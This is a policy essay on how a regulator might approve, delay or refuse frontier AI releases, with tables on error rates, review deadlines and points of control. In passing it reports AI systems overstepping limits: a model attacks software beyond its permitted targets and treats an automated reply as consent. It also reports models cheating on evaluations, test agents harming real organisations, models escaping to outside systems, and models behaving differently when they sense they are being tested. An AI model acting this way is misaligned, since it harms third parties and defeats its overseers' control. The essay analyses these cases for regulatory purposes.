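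Carpenter and Ezell compared AI with drugs, which have the longest history of approval regulation, and found that AI is poorly suited to such regulation in several respects. A drug is one molecule, so every patient who takes it adds to the evidence about the same product. Larch may change Heron every month, and customers may fine-tune the model or connect it to tools, so what officials learn about one version may not be true of the next.

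Drug reviewers also know most of what can go wrong. For instance, they look for liver damage because doctors have measured it for decades, and a large trial shows how often it happens. AI testers have no comparable list of known harms. Some of the outcomes they fear most have never happened, so they can't measure how often those outcomes occur, and they mostly look for dangers that someone has already imagined. Stress tests of financial firms had the same weakness before the 2008 financial crisis, because they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

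A drug company also can't easily hide a trial, because it has to tell the FDA about a drug before testing it on people, and hospitals and outside statisticians usually take part. Larch could run a test on Heron a hundred times on its own computers and send the official only the ten best results.

Carpenter and Ezell, writing in 2024, thought the biggest obstacles were enforcing the rules and the lack of established warning signs for a catastrophe. For hacking, tests such as ExploitBench and AISI's simulated company network have since made the lack of warning signs less of a problem. These tests are only stand-ins for real attacks, but drug regulators also accept stand-ins, such as whether a tumour shrinks rather than whether the patient lives longer. There is still no equally direct test for whether a model might deceive its developers or escape their control.

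Carpenter and Ezell did not conclude that approval could never work for AI. From 1906, American law let officials remove bad drugs from sale, but review before sale came only in the 1930s, after the science of testing had improved. The 2025 bill would allow similar learning. The Energy Department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, possibly including licences, based on its test results, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that it may be too late to learn from experience if the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

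### How often the official would be wrong

When dangerous models are rare, most refusals are mistaken even if the test is fairly accurate. If 2 of 100 submitted models were dangerous, a test that catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and passes 90 per cent of safe ones would refuse about 10 safe models and 1 or 2 dangerous ones. A hundred submissions over a few years is realistic, since Kumar and Manning forecast that about that many models will cross the European compute threshold between the start of 2026 and the middle of 2028.

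If the official refuses every model that fails, these are the average results:

| | Refused | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 dangerous models | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 98 safe models | 9.8 | 88.2 |

On average, she refuses 11.4 models, and about 86 per cent of those refusals are wrong. The test is still useful, because without it both dangerous models would reach the public, instead of an average of 0.4.

If each wrong refusal keeps a safe model off the market for 30 days, and each day of delay costs $10 million, as assumed for Heron, the 9.8 wrong refusals cost developers $2.94 billion. The test also lets the official stop 1.6 dangerous releases. It is therefore worth its cost if one dangerous release would cause more than about $1.8 billion of damage, leaving aside what customers lose by waiting.

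She could reduce wrong refusals by running a second test. The next table assumes that this test is as accurate as the first and that their errors are unrelated.

| When she refuses | Dangerous models refused | Dangerous models cleared | Safe models refused | Share of refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model fails a single test | 1.6 | 0.4 | 9.8 | 14% |
| The model fails both tests | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 57% |
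| The model fails either test | 1.9 | 0.1 | 18.6 | 9% |

Denying permission only to models that fail both tests lets through nearly all the safe ones, but almost doubles the number of dangerous ones approved. In practice, the second test would help less than the table suggests, because both teams might miss the same way of getting around a model's refusals. It would therefore be better to treat a failed first test as a reason to look more closely, with different testers and methods, than as grounds for denying permission.

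The official also won't know how accurate her test is, because she might see two dangerous models in three years, while a drug reviewer can learn from thousands of patients. Even if both models failed the test, that wouldn't show that it catches all dangerous models, since a test that catches only 22 per cent of them has about a one in twenty chance of catching both.

### Deadlines and what happens when they pass

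Epoch AI found that a leading model stayed in the lead for a median of 49 days. A 30-day review would take up 61 per cent of that period, and a 60-day review would outlast it. How much Larch would lose from a review depends heavily on whether its rivals have to wait too.

| If Heron would otherwise have led for 49 days | 30-day review | 60-day review |
|---|---|---|
| Only Larch waits | Leads for 19 days | A rival overtakes it 11 days before release |
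| Every leading developer waits equally long | Leads for 49 days, starting a month later | Leads for 49 days, starting two months later |
| Only Larch waits, but it applies 21 days before Heron is ready to release | Leads for 40 days | Leads for 10 days |

A uniform delay therefore does little to change who is ahead, though customers get every model later. Reviews of different lengths are the problem. If the NSA clears a rival after 30 days and takes 60 to review Heron, Larch loses 30 of its 49 days in the lead because of a scheduling decision. The official should have to give written reasons for an extension. Larch would also benefit from applying early, as in the bottom row, provided the model it submits is close enough to the finished one.

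Some leading models would lose their whole lead even in a 30-day review. But a model can sell well from second place, and the public loses little when the best model available is a few points worse for a month. The median time in the lead is a better argument against very slow reviews. *Certified Safe* reports that the FDA now takes six to ten months to review a drug application. At the median rate, the lead would change roughly four to six times in that period.

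If the deadline passes without a decision, Gottheimer's bill lets the developer release the model. This default clearance stops officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, and gives Congress a reason to pay for enough reviewers. But if reviewers fall behind, dangerous models could be released before their reviews are finished. In the hypothetical example, suppose reviewers finish only 80 of the 100 reviews on time, and the other 20 models are a typical mix of safe and dangerous. The average number of dangerous models released rises from 0.4 to 0.72. If late models were refused by default, the average would be 0.32, but 27 safe models would be held up, compared with about 10 when all reviews finish on time.

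Developers might also create the backlog by submitting several models in the same week. A law could pause the review period while a developer is late with an answer, and limit how many reviews one firm can have open at a time.

The best default probably depends on how Larch plans to release Heron. If Heron is a hosted model, the law could let Larch sell to vetted customers when the deadline passes and to everyone else a few weeks later, unless a judge agreed to more time. The official could still withdraw the model if the review ended badly. If Larch wants to publish the weights, a missed deadline could lead to a release that nobody can undo. The case for making Larch wait is therefore much stronger, although that rule would be harder to defend in court.

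### Recommendation, decision and conditions

Once testing ends, the technical staff should make a written recommendation and a named official should decide. Separating the recommendation from the decision makes political interference easier to detect. If the staff recommend approval and the official refuses, Larch and the courts can ask why.

Under Gottheimer's bill, the developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, so they are almost as binding as a decision. The bill's strength depends on what the NSA may recommend. If it can ask only for improvements, such as better refusals, Larch can always make them and release Heron. If it can recommend waiting until hospitals have fixed their software, it can block the release.

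The FRONTIER Act doesn't require anyone to decide before a model's release whether the public should get it. Under the bill, a licensed auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, according to *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026). The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. The Secretary might never consider Heron unless an auditor reports such a risk.

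Sexton wants defenders of critical infrastructure to get new models first, and wants every decision to be temporary and reversible as far as possible. The official could approve sales of Heron to hospitals and their software suppliers for 60 days, then to other vetted businesses, then to the public. This would cost Larch less than a refusal. It would also make the wrong refusals in the hypothetical example less costly, since the developers of the 9.8 safe models could sell to some customers in the meantime.

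A refusal should also expire, perhaps after 90 days, unless the official renews it. By then Alder might have published Curlew, which can attack the same hospitals, and holding back Heron would protect almost nobody. An expiry date would make the official look again at what rivals have released. She might otherwise avoid looking, because she could have to admit that the refusal no longer served a purpose.

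### Appeal

Larch might think that the testers made a technical mistake or that the official exceeded her powers. A judge can rule on the official's powers but is poorly equipped to assess the testing, so a small panel of independent specialists should hear technical appeals. The panel would have to work quickly, because if Larch waits four months for a ruling, Heron's seven weeks as the leading model will be long over and winning will be worth much less. Ten days might be enough if the panel only reviewed the existing test records and repeated the disputed tests.

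The law should normally keep Heron off the market during the appeal, because upholding the refusal would be useless if attackers already had the model. Larch also can't challenge the results of secret tests without seeing them. One solution is to let a few of its lawyers and engineers with security clearances examine the evidence.

Appeals also tend to push decisions toward approval. Larch has a strong reason to challenge a refusal, but a hospital that fears an approval may not learn about it until Heron is on sale. An official who wanted to avoid appeals might therefore approve too much. To balance this, the technical staff could have the right to ask the panel to review an approval that went against their recommendation.

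### Review after changes

Gottheimer's bill requires a new review before a developer deploys a substantially modified model. If each review took 30 days and Larch updated Heron monthly, the model would always be under review. A standard test of each version, taking perhaps two days, would limit full reviews to the changes that need them.

Officials also need to revisit models that haven't changed, because users may find a new jailbreak or build tools that make the old model more dangerous. Approving Heron on a promise that Larch will study these problems later would be risky. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. Larch would have a stronger reason to deliver the promised work if the approval expired after a year without it.

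### Where the gate should stand

All these steps concern release, but several of the incidents that alarmed people in 2026 happened before release, while developers were testing the models or using them internally. Some of the models reached computers outside the firm without permission. In the best-known case, in July, an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face. A review that began when the developer asked to release the model would have come too late to prevent this.

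The 2025 bill covers some of this period. Any developer that takes steps to start training an advanced system must take part in the programme, but the bill bans only unauthorised deployment outside the developer's custody. Officials could therefore demand information about Heron while Larch was still building it, though they could not stop Larch from using it internally.

*Certified Safe* goes much further. Its process has five phases, and the developer needs the regulator's approval to move on from each:

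| Phase | What the developer does | What the regulator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Reports how much compute it plans to use | Whether the process applies |
| Before training | Submits its design, timetable, forecasts of capability, safety measures and security arrangements | Whether training may begin |
| Training | Tests the model at set points and helps plan the final tests | Whether to continue, tighten security or pause |
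| Compliance | Carries out the agreed tests | Whether and how the developer may deploy |
| After deployment | Keeps the required safeguards in place | Whether the approval should stand |

The forecasts are the most original part. Larch would have to predict a range for Heron's performance at several points in training. If Heron did much better than the range, Larch would have to revise its forecasts, and the regulator could demand stronger security or stop the training. Larch would have a reason to forecast honestly, because forecasting too high would mean paying for unnecessary security, and forecasting too low could lead to a pause. Larch and the regulator would also agree on the release requirements during training, which would save time at the end.

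The weakness is that developers can't always predict what a model will be able to do. *Certified Safe* accepts that a very new design may need a wide range, but almost any result would fall inside a wide enough range. The scheme also works best when training has a clear end. If Larch keeps training Heron while its staff use it, the phases overlap and the official has to decide which rules apply.

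The government advises developers to make the earliest checks themselves. In October 2026 the standards agency NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices, which The National Law Review summarises. A developer should assess the risks before each training run, test or deployment, and begin only when its leaders are satisfied, though one assessment can cover several runs. Before restarting after an incident, it should check that its monitoring and shutdown systems work, for instance by replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. These precautions are sensible, but Larch's managers decide whether the risk is acceptable.

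An official could take over that decision at different points, and what she can know changes with each:

| Gate | Main dangers it addresses | What she can know by then | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Theft of the weights, unsafe training set-ups | Plans and forecasts | Delays to harmless projects |
| Before internal use | Theft, unauthorised actions by the model, misuse by staff | Results of short tests | Slower research at the firm |
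| Before release | Misuse by outsiders | Results of a full review | Delays for customers |

A full review at every gate would be excessive. If Larch had to wait 30 days before training, 30 before internal use and 30 before release, each model would be delayed by three months, and most of the early reviews would concern models whose abilities nobody could yet measure. The first gate should mainly check Larch's security, and a licence covering all its data centres would do this without a separate application for each training run.

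The stronger case is for a short check before Larch's staff give Heron tools, internet access or long tasks to do alone. The official would check that Larch can detect and stop unauthorised activity, which takes days rather than weeks. Larch could do low-risk research with Heron on isolated computers in the meantime. This check would probably also raise fewer free-speech problems than one at release, because it controls how a firm runs its computers and doesn't stop anyone from publishing.

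Government testing can be dangerous too, since a tester may connect a model to real systems by mistake. The official's laboratory should therefore meet the same standard before it runs Heron.

Outside evaluators working inside the firm could replace some of these gates. NJ 101.5 reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said that his company would provide desks, badges and laptops. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Evaluators at Larch could have seen Heron attacking hospital software weeks before any application reached the official. But they couldn't have ordered Larch to stop, and Larch could have asked them to leave unless the law protected their access.

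They would be particularly useful for enforcing a gate on internal use. A release is public, so the official will know if Larch skips the review. But if Larch's engineers start using Heron before she has agreed, she will find out only if someone inside the company tells her.

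## Getting the expertise to judge a model

Wherever a regulator puts its checks, it needs people who can find out what Heron can do, and most of them work for Larch or its rivals. A government can recruit some of them and buy computers, but only Larch can supply an unreleased version of Heron or the records of its training.

### What a review needs

| What a review needs | What the official does with it | Who can supply it |
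|---|---|---|
| Specialist staff | Designs tests and interprets the results | Mostly developers, with some public and private testers |
| Elicitation skill | Gets Heron to show the most it can do | Good testers anywhere, but Larch knows Heron best |
| Computing power | Runs Heron many times on long tasks | Anyone with the money |
| Unreleased versions | Tests Heron before release and without its safeguards | Only Larch |
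| Training and test records | Checks what Larch taught Heron and which tests went badly | Only Larch |

The computing power for testing a model is fairly cheap. On 1 December 2026 AISI published a test in which two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a well-protected simulated company network in every run they completed. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run cost $429 with the older model and $168 with the newer one, so a hundred runs would cost roughly $17,000 to $43,000. Time may be scarcer in a 30-day review, because the median run with the older model took nearly 43 hours.

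Skill in testing models is harder to buy. The task was easier than a real attack in some ways, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and nobody was defending the network. But AISI warned that better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance could have improved the results. A less skilled team might have seen the same models fail and concluded that they were harmless.

A model's success on a test can also mislead evaluators. In July AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's working to learn whether it really solved a problem or failed only because the question was faulty.

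The official, by contrast, needs the records to interpret the test results. Suppose Heron refuses every request to attack the test hospital. The records might show that Larch had trained it on hundreds of very similar requests. The official could then infer little from the refusals about how Heron would respond to a criminal who words things differently. She could ask for the version from before that training, but only if she knows it exists.

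### The state of the public testers

The American testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), published in November. In August Sexton had put its budget at $15 million. According to IFP, Congress appropriated $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and the centre also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. Adding half the loan to the appropriation gives $15 million, which explains the difference. That fiscal year ended on 30 September, so the lower figure was probably right by November, unless someone had extended the loan.

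Either sum is tiny compared with the firms' revenue. In September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, or about $8 million an hour. If so, OpenAI takes in as much as CAISI's $10 million appropriation in an hour and a quarter. IFP estimates the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so the appropriation would pay for 28 of them if CAISI spent it on nothing else.

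The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned after three months. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that Raman, a former dean of engineering who already ran the office that oversees the centre, then became acting director. He still held both jobs in November.

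In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, Transformer reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The halt was partial, since the centre's report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, and at about the same time the centre and AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, which is also Chinese. The public seems to have lost the results for American models, the only ones whose release an American regulator could stop.

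By October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The Associated Press later said that officials had been told to report there informally. Some people hope this will bring the centre more influence and money. It needs the influence, because its tests of Anthropic's models apparently had little effect on the decision to restrict them in June. But testers who report to the politicians who decide will find it harder to write a recommendation those politicians dislike.

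Britain's AISI has far more resources. It lists funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion. In October the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for their mid-2026 models credit AISI with finding several weaknesses and the American centre with none. That may reflect what the Americans chose to share with the companies, since Transformer describes the centre's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington.

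AISI still has no power to regulate. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article in The Star, reports that AISI's researchers get no information about how the leading models are trained. AISI says on its website that it has "privileged access" to companies' "development approaches". Both could be true if the companies discuss their safeguards and plans with AISI but not the details of training.

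Estimates of the cost of an adequate American centre vary. IFP estimates $26 million a year for a minimal version and $84 million for one that could do everything the administration has asked of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* suggests $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up, partly because it includes high-security computing facilities. Representative Obernolte thinks the centre needs about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, but his bill provides $20 million. Neither think tank's estimates cover a compulsory regime with deadlines, which would need reviewers available whenever a developer applied.

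### What access can reveal

AISI's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, published on 28 September 2026, shows what testers can learn with a developer's help. AISI had access to the model before its public release, with the classifiers that block hacking switched off. It gave the model a security task in a simulation, with a limited set of permitted targets. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model went beyond those targets and completed an attack on other people's software in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 never did.

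A tester with an ordinary customer account would probably have missed this, because OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks. The testers could also read the model's reasoning. The model often asked for permission and got an automatic reply telling it to use its judgement. It sometimes treated that reply as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Someone who saw only the model's actions could have mistaken this for a simple misunderstanding.

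The percentages don't predict what the model will do in ordinary use, because it may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. AISI considered this the test's main weakness. It also found information about earlier incidents valuable for designing such tests. Developers hold most of that information, so a regulator that wants good tests needs their incident logs as well as their models.

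Testing of this kind needs secure premises. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine cyber test in which agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. If the best-funded public tester in the world can lose control of a test, a new regulator with a tenth of the money should expect to as well. The regulator would be safer paying for isolated computers before asking for Heron without safeguards.

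### Hiring from the developers and charging them fees

The simplest way to get expertise is to hire people who have it. AISI pays most staff up to £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wants experts to come to the American centre for "tours of duty", and the draft Great American AI Act would let the centre pay them more than the normal government scale. Short stays suit this field fairly well, because someone who left Larch three years ago may know little about how it trains models now.

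Secondment, in which Larch lends the official an engineer and takes him back a year later, is riskier. The engineer would probably own Larch shares and hope for a promotion there. Barring him from reviewing Heron wouldn't solve the problem, because with only three leading developers, he would instead review a model from one of Larch's two closest rivals and read its secrets. Secondees could safely build tests and train other staff, but people with no job at a developer to return to should do the reviews. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining. Burns's dismissal, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, shows that a government may also distrust an expert because of where he used to work.

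Fees could pay for the staff. American drug companies have paid the FDA to review their products since 1992, and approval times roughly halved over the following decade. The fees now cover about two thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs, and a full application costs more than $4 million. A similar fee for reviewing Heron would equal about half a day of the sales assumed earlier, and Larch would easily earn it back if the review were faster.

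The FDA accepted deadlines in return for the money. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, and two colleagues found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. The estimate was very uncertain, and FDA staff disputed the data. If the effect is real, the deadline probably caused it rather than the fee, but an industry that pays for reviews is well placed to bargain for deadlines.

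The FDA also collects from hundreds of companies. If five AI developers shared the $84 million in IFP's larger estimate, each would pay $16.8 million, and the regulator would lose a fifth of its income whenever one of them stopped building frontier models. That might make its managers reluctant to refuse Heron. A levy fixed by law and topped up from taxes when a payer drops out would remove most of this pressure. The levy should also be the same whether the official approves or refuses a model.

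### Evaluators in the developer's offices

Larch could instead give outside evaluators desks and badges, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do. By December OpenAI was allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators", according to thezvi in *AI #197*. These evaluators could ask the engineers what had gone wrong that week, but the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit their access.

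American bank regulators have had staff inside the largest banks for decades and have a legal right to examine everything. In May 2012 the New York Times reported that about 110 examiners from two agencies worked inside JPMorgan Chase. That year the bank lost about $6.2 billion on trades by its chief investment office, where neither agency had stationed examiners. Senate investigators later found that the bank had omitted information about the trades from its routine reports to one of the agencies.

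A legal right of access doesn't help much if evaluators are looking in the wrong place. Larch could seat them beside its safety team while another team elsewhere in the building used Heron to write attack software. The evaluators would need an automatic record of every large training run and every internal use of Heron with its safeguards off, so that they could choose what to inspect.

They may also come to see problems the way Larch does. The main regulator of national banks normally moves the examiner in charge of a large bank after five years, and the law bars senior examiners, for a year after they leave the regulator, from joining a bank they supervised. Five years is too long in AI, where a generation of models can come and go in a year, and one or two years would be more sensible.

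The number of people needed is manageable. Ten evaluators at each of the three leading American developers would cost about $10.5 million a year at IFP's rate. That is slightly more than CAISI's whole appropriation, but less than OpenAI's reported revenue for an hour and a half.

### Private auditors and the developer's own staff

The Great American AI Act draft would have private firms do much of the checking. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, CAISSI would license "independent verification organisations", and each large developer would have to hire one as its auditor. The auditor would get enough access to the developer's materials to check whether the developer followed its own safety framework and to judge whether the framework was adequate. CAISSI could revoke the licence of an auditor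 that lost its independence or used obsolete methods.

Sexton sees advantages in this, because private firms might work faster than a government agency and a president would find it harder to interfere with their judgements. However, the firms would have more trouble getting classified information, and because the developers pay them, they might approve whatever they are shown. The draft adds to that risk by protecting auditors from claims for losses caused by a model they audited, so an auditor that overlooked Heron's attacks on hospitals could lose only its licence.

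The auditors' trustworthiness depends mostly on who chooses them. If Larch can pick from six licensed firms and replace any it dislikes, the strictest firm will soon have little work. The official could instead assign the auditor and set the fee, with Larch paying. She would still need good staff of her own to recognise when an auditor's methods are obsolete. There may also not be six competent firms, since they would recruit from the same small group of people as the government and the developers.

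The cheapest source of expertise is Larch itself. The official could authorise some of Larch's engineers to check Heron on her behalf, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does with aircraft manufacturers. The FAA could not employ enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, and manufacturers' staff did much of this work safely for decades.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how delegating certification work to a manufacturer can fail. About 1,500 Boeing employees did certification work for the FAA, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA initially delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, but had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016. During that period Boeing made a piece of flight-control software much more powerful, and important FAA officials did not learn of the change. The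 software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of the authorised Boeing employees who answered reported possible undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. An engineer at Larch who delayed Heron would be in the same position, and might also have most of his savings in Larch shares.

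Delegation is still reasonable for work that the official can easily repeat. Larch's staff could run the standard test on each monthly update, and the official's team could rerun one in ten without warning. Larch should not judge whether Heron can attack a hospital, or whether a change to the model is big enough to report to her. The 737 MAX became dangerous partly because Boeing changed something the FAA thought it already understood.

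### Compulsion or goodwill

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro argues that the government should work with developers instead of requiring them to get permission before releasing a model. He writes that the major developers have mostly cooperated with government testing, and that voluntary agreements give officials access to advanced systems without making the companies their opponents.

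AISI's record partly supports him. It got early access to GPT-6 Astra without safeguards, though it could not have forced OpenAI to provide the model early or to remove the safeguards. Working with AISI can also benefit a developer, which gets skilled testing free and gives up little in return. AISI's testers broke through the safeguards of an OpenAI chatbot in about six hours, then passed on the results so that the company could fix the problem.

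The same record shows the limits of goodwill. Companies have been willing to share models, which AISI helps them improve, but apparently not the details of training, which would be valuable to a rival and might embarrass the firm. Goodwill also varies between firms, and the developer with the most to hide has the least reason to cooperate. A regulator that must decide whether Heron's refusals are more than a trained response to the test needs the training records whether or not Larch wants to share them, and compulsion is the only reliable way to get them.

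Castro's side has a good reply, which is that requiring permission would make developers less open with testers. At present, when AISI finds a weakness, Larch has to do some repair work. Under a permission regime, the same finding could also delay Heron, at a cost of $10 million a day. Engineers who used to tell testers where to look would start clearing their answers with lawyers, who would hand over only what the law listed. Nobody has measured this effect for AI, but it very likely exists.

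Other industries have made it less risky to share information with regulators. A bank can show its examiners confidential legal advice and keep the right to withhold it from people who sue, so its lawyers have one less reason to object. In aviation, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others since 1976, and the FAA generally doesn't penalise an unintentional breach that someone reports promptly this way. The FAA's compulsory rules still apply to everyone, so the scheme adds to the information officials can already compel.

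An AI law could similarly require a fixed list of material: the versions of Heron before and after its safety training, every result from tests of dangerous abilities, the incident log and the date internal use began. For anything else Larch volunteered, the official could promise not to fine it for problems it had reported and fixed. She should not promise to ignore the information when deciding about the release. Otherwise, by reporting that Heron attacks hospitals, Larch could stop her from refusing the release for that reason.

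She also needs a way to hear from employees when the company stays silent. Under the Great American AI Act draft, a worker punished for reporting a breach of federal AI law could get his job back with double back pay. That won't fully compensate someone whose shares in Larch were worth millions, but it might be enough to persuade an engineer who knows the incident log is incomplete to report it.

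### Regulators with no frontier developer at home

Most governments have no leading developer to compel, hire from or visit. The European Union's experience with Mythos Preview suggests that this can limit their access to models. Seven weeks after Anthropic announced the model, the New York Times article reported that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to have received it for safety testing. Castro notes that European officials were frustrated at being left out of some testing arrangements. The EU's AI Act gives them powers over models on the European market, but Anthropic had not put Mythos Preview on general sale.

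Castro blames Europe's reliance on legal duties and penalties, which he thinks makes the EU an adversary. That may be part of the explanation, but Australia, Canada, Japan and Singapore have AI safety institutes and no law like the EU's, and they didn't get the model either. AISI's advantage was probably its experience. It had been testing unreleased models since about the start of 2024, and its leaders included people who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so Anthropic had good reason to expect useful results and careful handling.

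Even AISI's access is fragile. As worded, the Commerce Department's June letter required Anthropic to get a licence before British government testers could use its newest models. Britain is also becoming more dependent on the companies. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that Britain's new biosecurity programme will get up to £200 million in credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, about three times AISI's annual budget. If Britain later set up a permission regime, its officials would have to consider that gift whenever they thought of refusing either firm permission.

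A European regulator could borrow expertise from Britain, which signed a joint statement on AI safety with Germany in June 2026 and has a research-sharing agreement with Australia's institute. But Britain's AISI keeps much of its work private, and a summary of someone else's test is a weak basis for a refusal that Larch will challenge in court. The regulator would need its own team, with access to Heron, to check the result.

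European testers could practise on open-weight models in the meantime. They can download Curlew the day Alder publishes it, remove its safeguards and study it for as long as they like, without help from Alder or Washington. They would learn most of the skills they need to review Heron, although by then it would be too late to refuse permission for Curlew's release.

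## Making a refusal hold

If the official refuses permission for Heron, Larch will probably obey, because it has offices, staff and customers in her country. But other people may already have a copy of the model or build one like it. To stop them, she needs a point of control, a place where an authority can physically or legally prevent people from training, running or distributing a model.

### Where an authority can intervene

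The table lists the points of control in the order they usually apply to a model. The numbers of firms are approximate, and the speeds are for an authority that already has the legal power to act.

| Point of control | Who holds it | How many | Speed | Reversible? | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Designers and manufacturers, under government export rules | One dominant designer (Nvidia) and one dominant manufacturer (TSMC) | Months to years | Yes, but buyers may have changed suppliers | Chips already sold, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips |
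| Data centres and cloud | Cloud companies, and developers with their own sites | Three very large companies, dozens of smaller ones | Hours to days | Yes | Foreign sites, private computers, small jobs |
| Stored weights | The developer, until it publishes or loses them | One firm per model, then anyone | Hours, if nobody else has a copy | Yes, if the developer keeps a sealed copy | Stolen and downloaded copies |
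| Hosted service | The developer | Three leading American firms | Minutes to hours | Yes | Answers that customers already have |
| Cloud marketplaces and app stores | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple | Four main companies in the US | Hours to days | Yes | Websites and direct downloads |
| Exports | The government, through the exporter | One authority per country | Hours by letter, months by regulation | Yes for access, no for weights already sent | Domestic customers, models already public |
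| Government purchasing | Government buyers | One government, many agencies | Weeks to months | Yes | Anyone who doesn't sell to the government |

The official can best enforce a refusal through Larch's hosted service, because she can stop one model there within hours and leave everything else running. A cloud company could cut off the data centre that Larch rents, but that would also stop Larch's harmless models.

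Government purchasing is the weakest point of control against criminals, though it can influence large suppliers. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill from October 2026 that would bar Chinese open-weight models from US government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. States can also use their budgets this way. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Oregon's governor ordered new purchasing safeguards in September, including independent safety reviews and consideration of a "kill switch" for some systems. A company that lost government customers under such rules could still sell to everyone else.

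### Hosted models and published weights

Customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so Larch can withdraw Heron from all of them at once by making its servers reject requests. In June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its directive on Fable 5, according to an article on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' analysis. Anthropic could restore the model just as easily eighteen days later because it still had the weights.

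The order also has to cover cloud marketplaces, since a company such as Amazon may run Heron on its own servers for Larch's customers. Even then, attackers keep any working exploits Heron has already written for them, and rivals keep any answers they have collected for distillation. A sudden withdrawal also takes Heron away from hospitals that use it to find flaws in their software.

The next export directive might work less well than the first. The same article reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect customers' citizenship and nationality, which could let it keep serving Americans under a similar letter.

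Published weights are much harder to withdraw because each copy works without the developer. If Alder published a model the size of Kimi K3 at noon, a stranger with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download all of it by 3:30 p.m. The official could order Hugging Face to delete its copy, but anyone who had already downloaded the model could post it elsewhere.

She can still make a published model less convenient to use. Few people own the 64 chips that Mozilla recommends for Kimi K3, so most users rent access from a company that does. If American cloud companies stopped offering Alder's model, ordinary customers and some careless criminals would give up, but an intelligence service or a gang prepared to rent chips under a false name would not.

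### One refusal, four models

Suppose the official refuses permission on the same day for four models that can all attack hospital software. Larch wants to sell Heron as a hosted service. Sedge, the American start-up, wants to publish Plover's weights, and Alder, the foreign company, wants to publish Curlew's. Larch has also built Osprey, which only its own engineers will use.

The refusal works well for Heron, and the main remaining danger is theft. If Larch has not launched Heron, customers never get access, and if Larch launches it anyway, she can have it switched off the same day.

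Plover is just as easy to stop before publication, because only Sedge has the weights. A few hours after publication, a refusal would have almost no effect. Fining Sedge might deter the next start-up but would not remove the copies already downloaded. She could instead let Sedge offer Plover as a hosted model for several months and decide later whether to allow the weights to be published. If outsiders found a way round its safeguards during that time, she could still withdraw it.

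She can't stop Alder from publishing Curlew. She can keep it out of American app stores, cloud marketplaces and government offices, but these measures may hurt defenders more than attackers. A hospital's software supplier would obey the ban and lose a useful tool for finding flaws, while a ransomware gang would download the model and use it.

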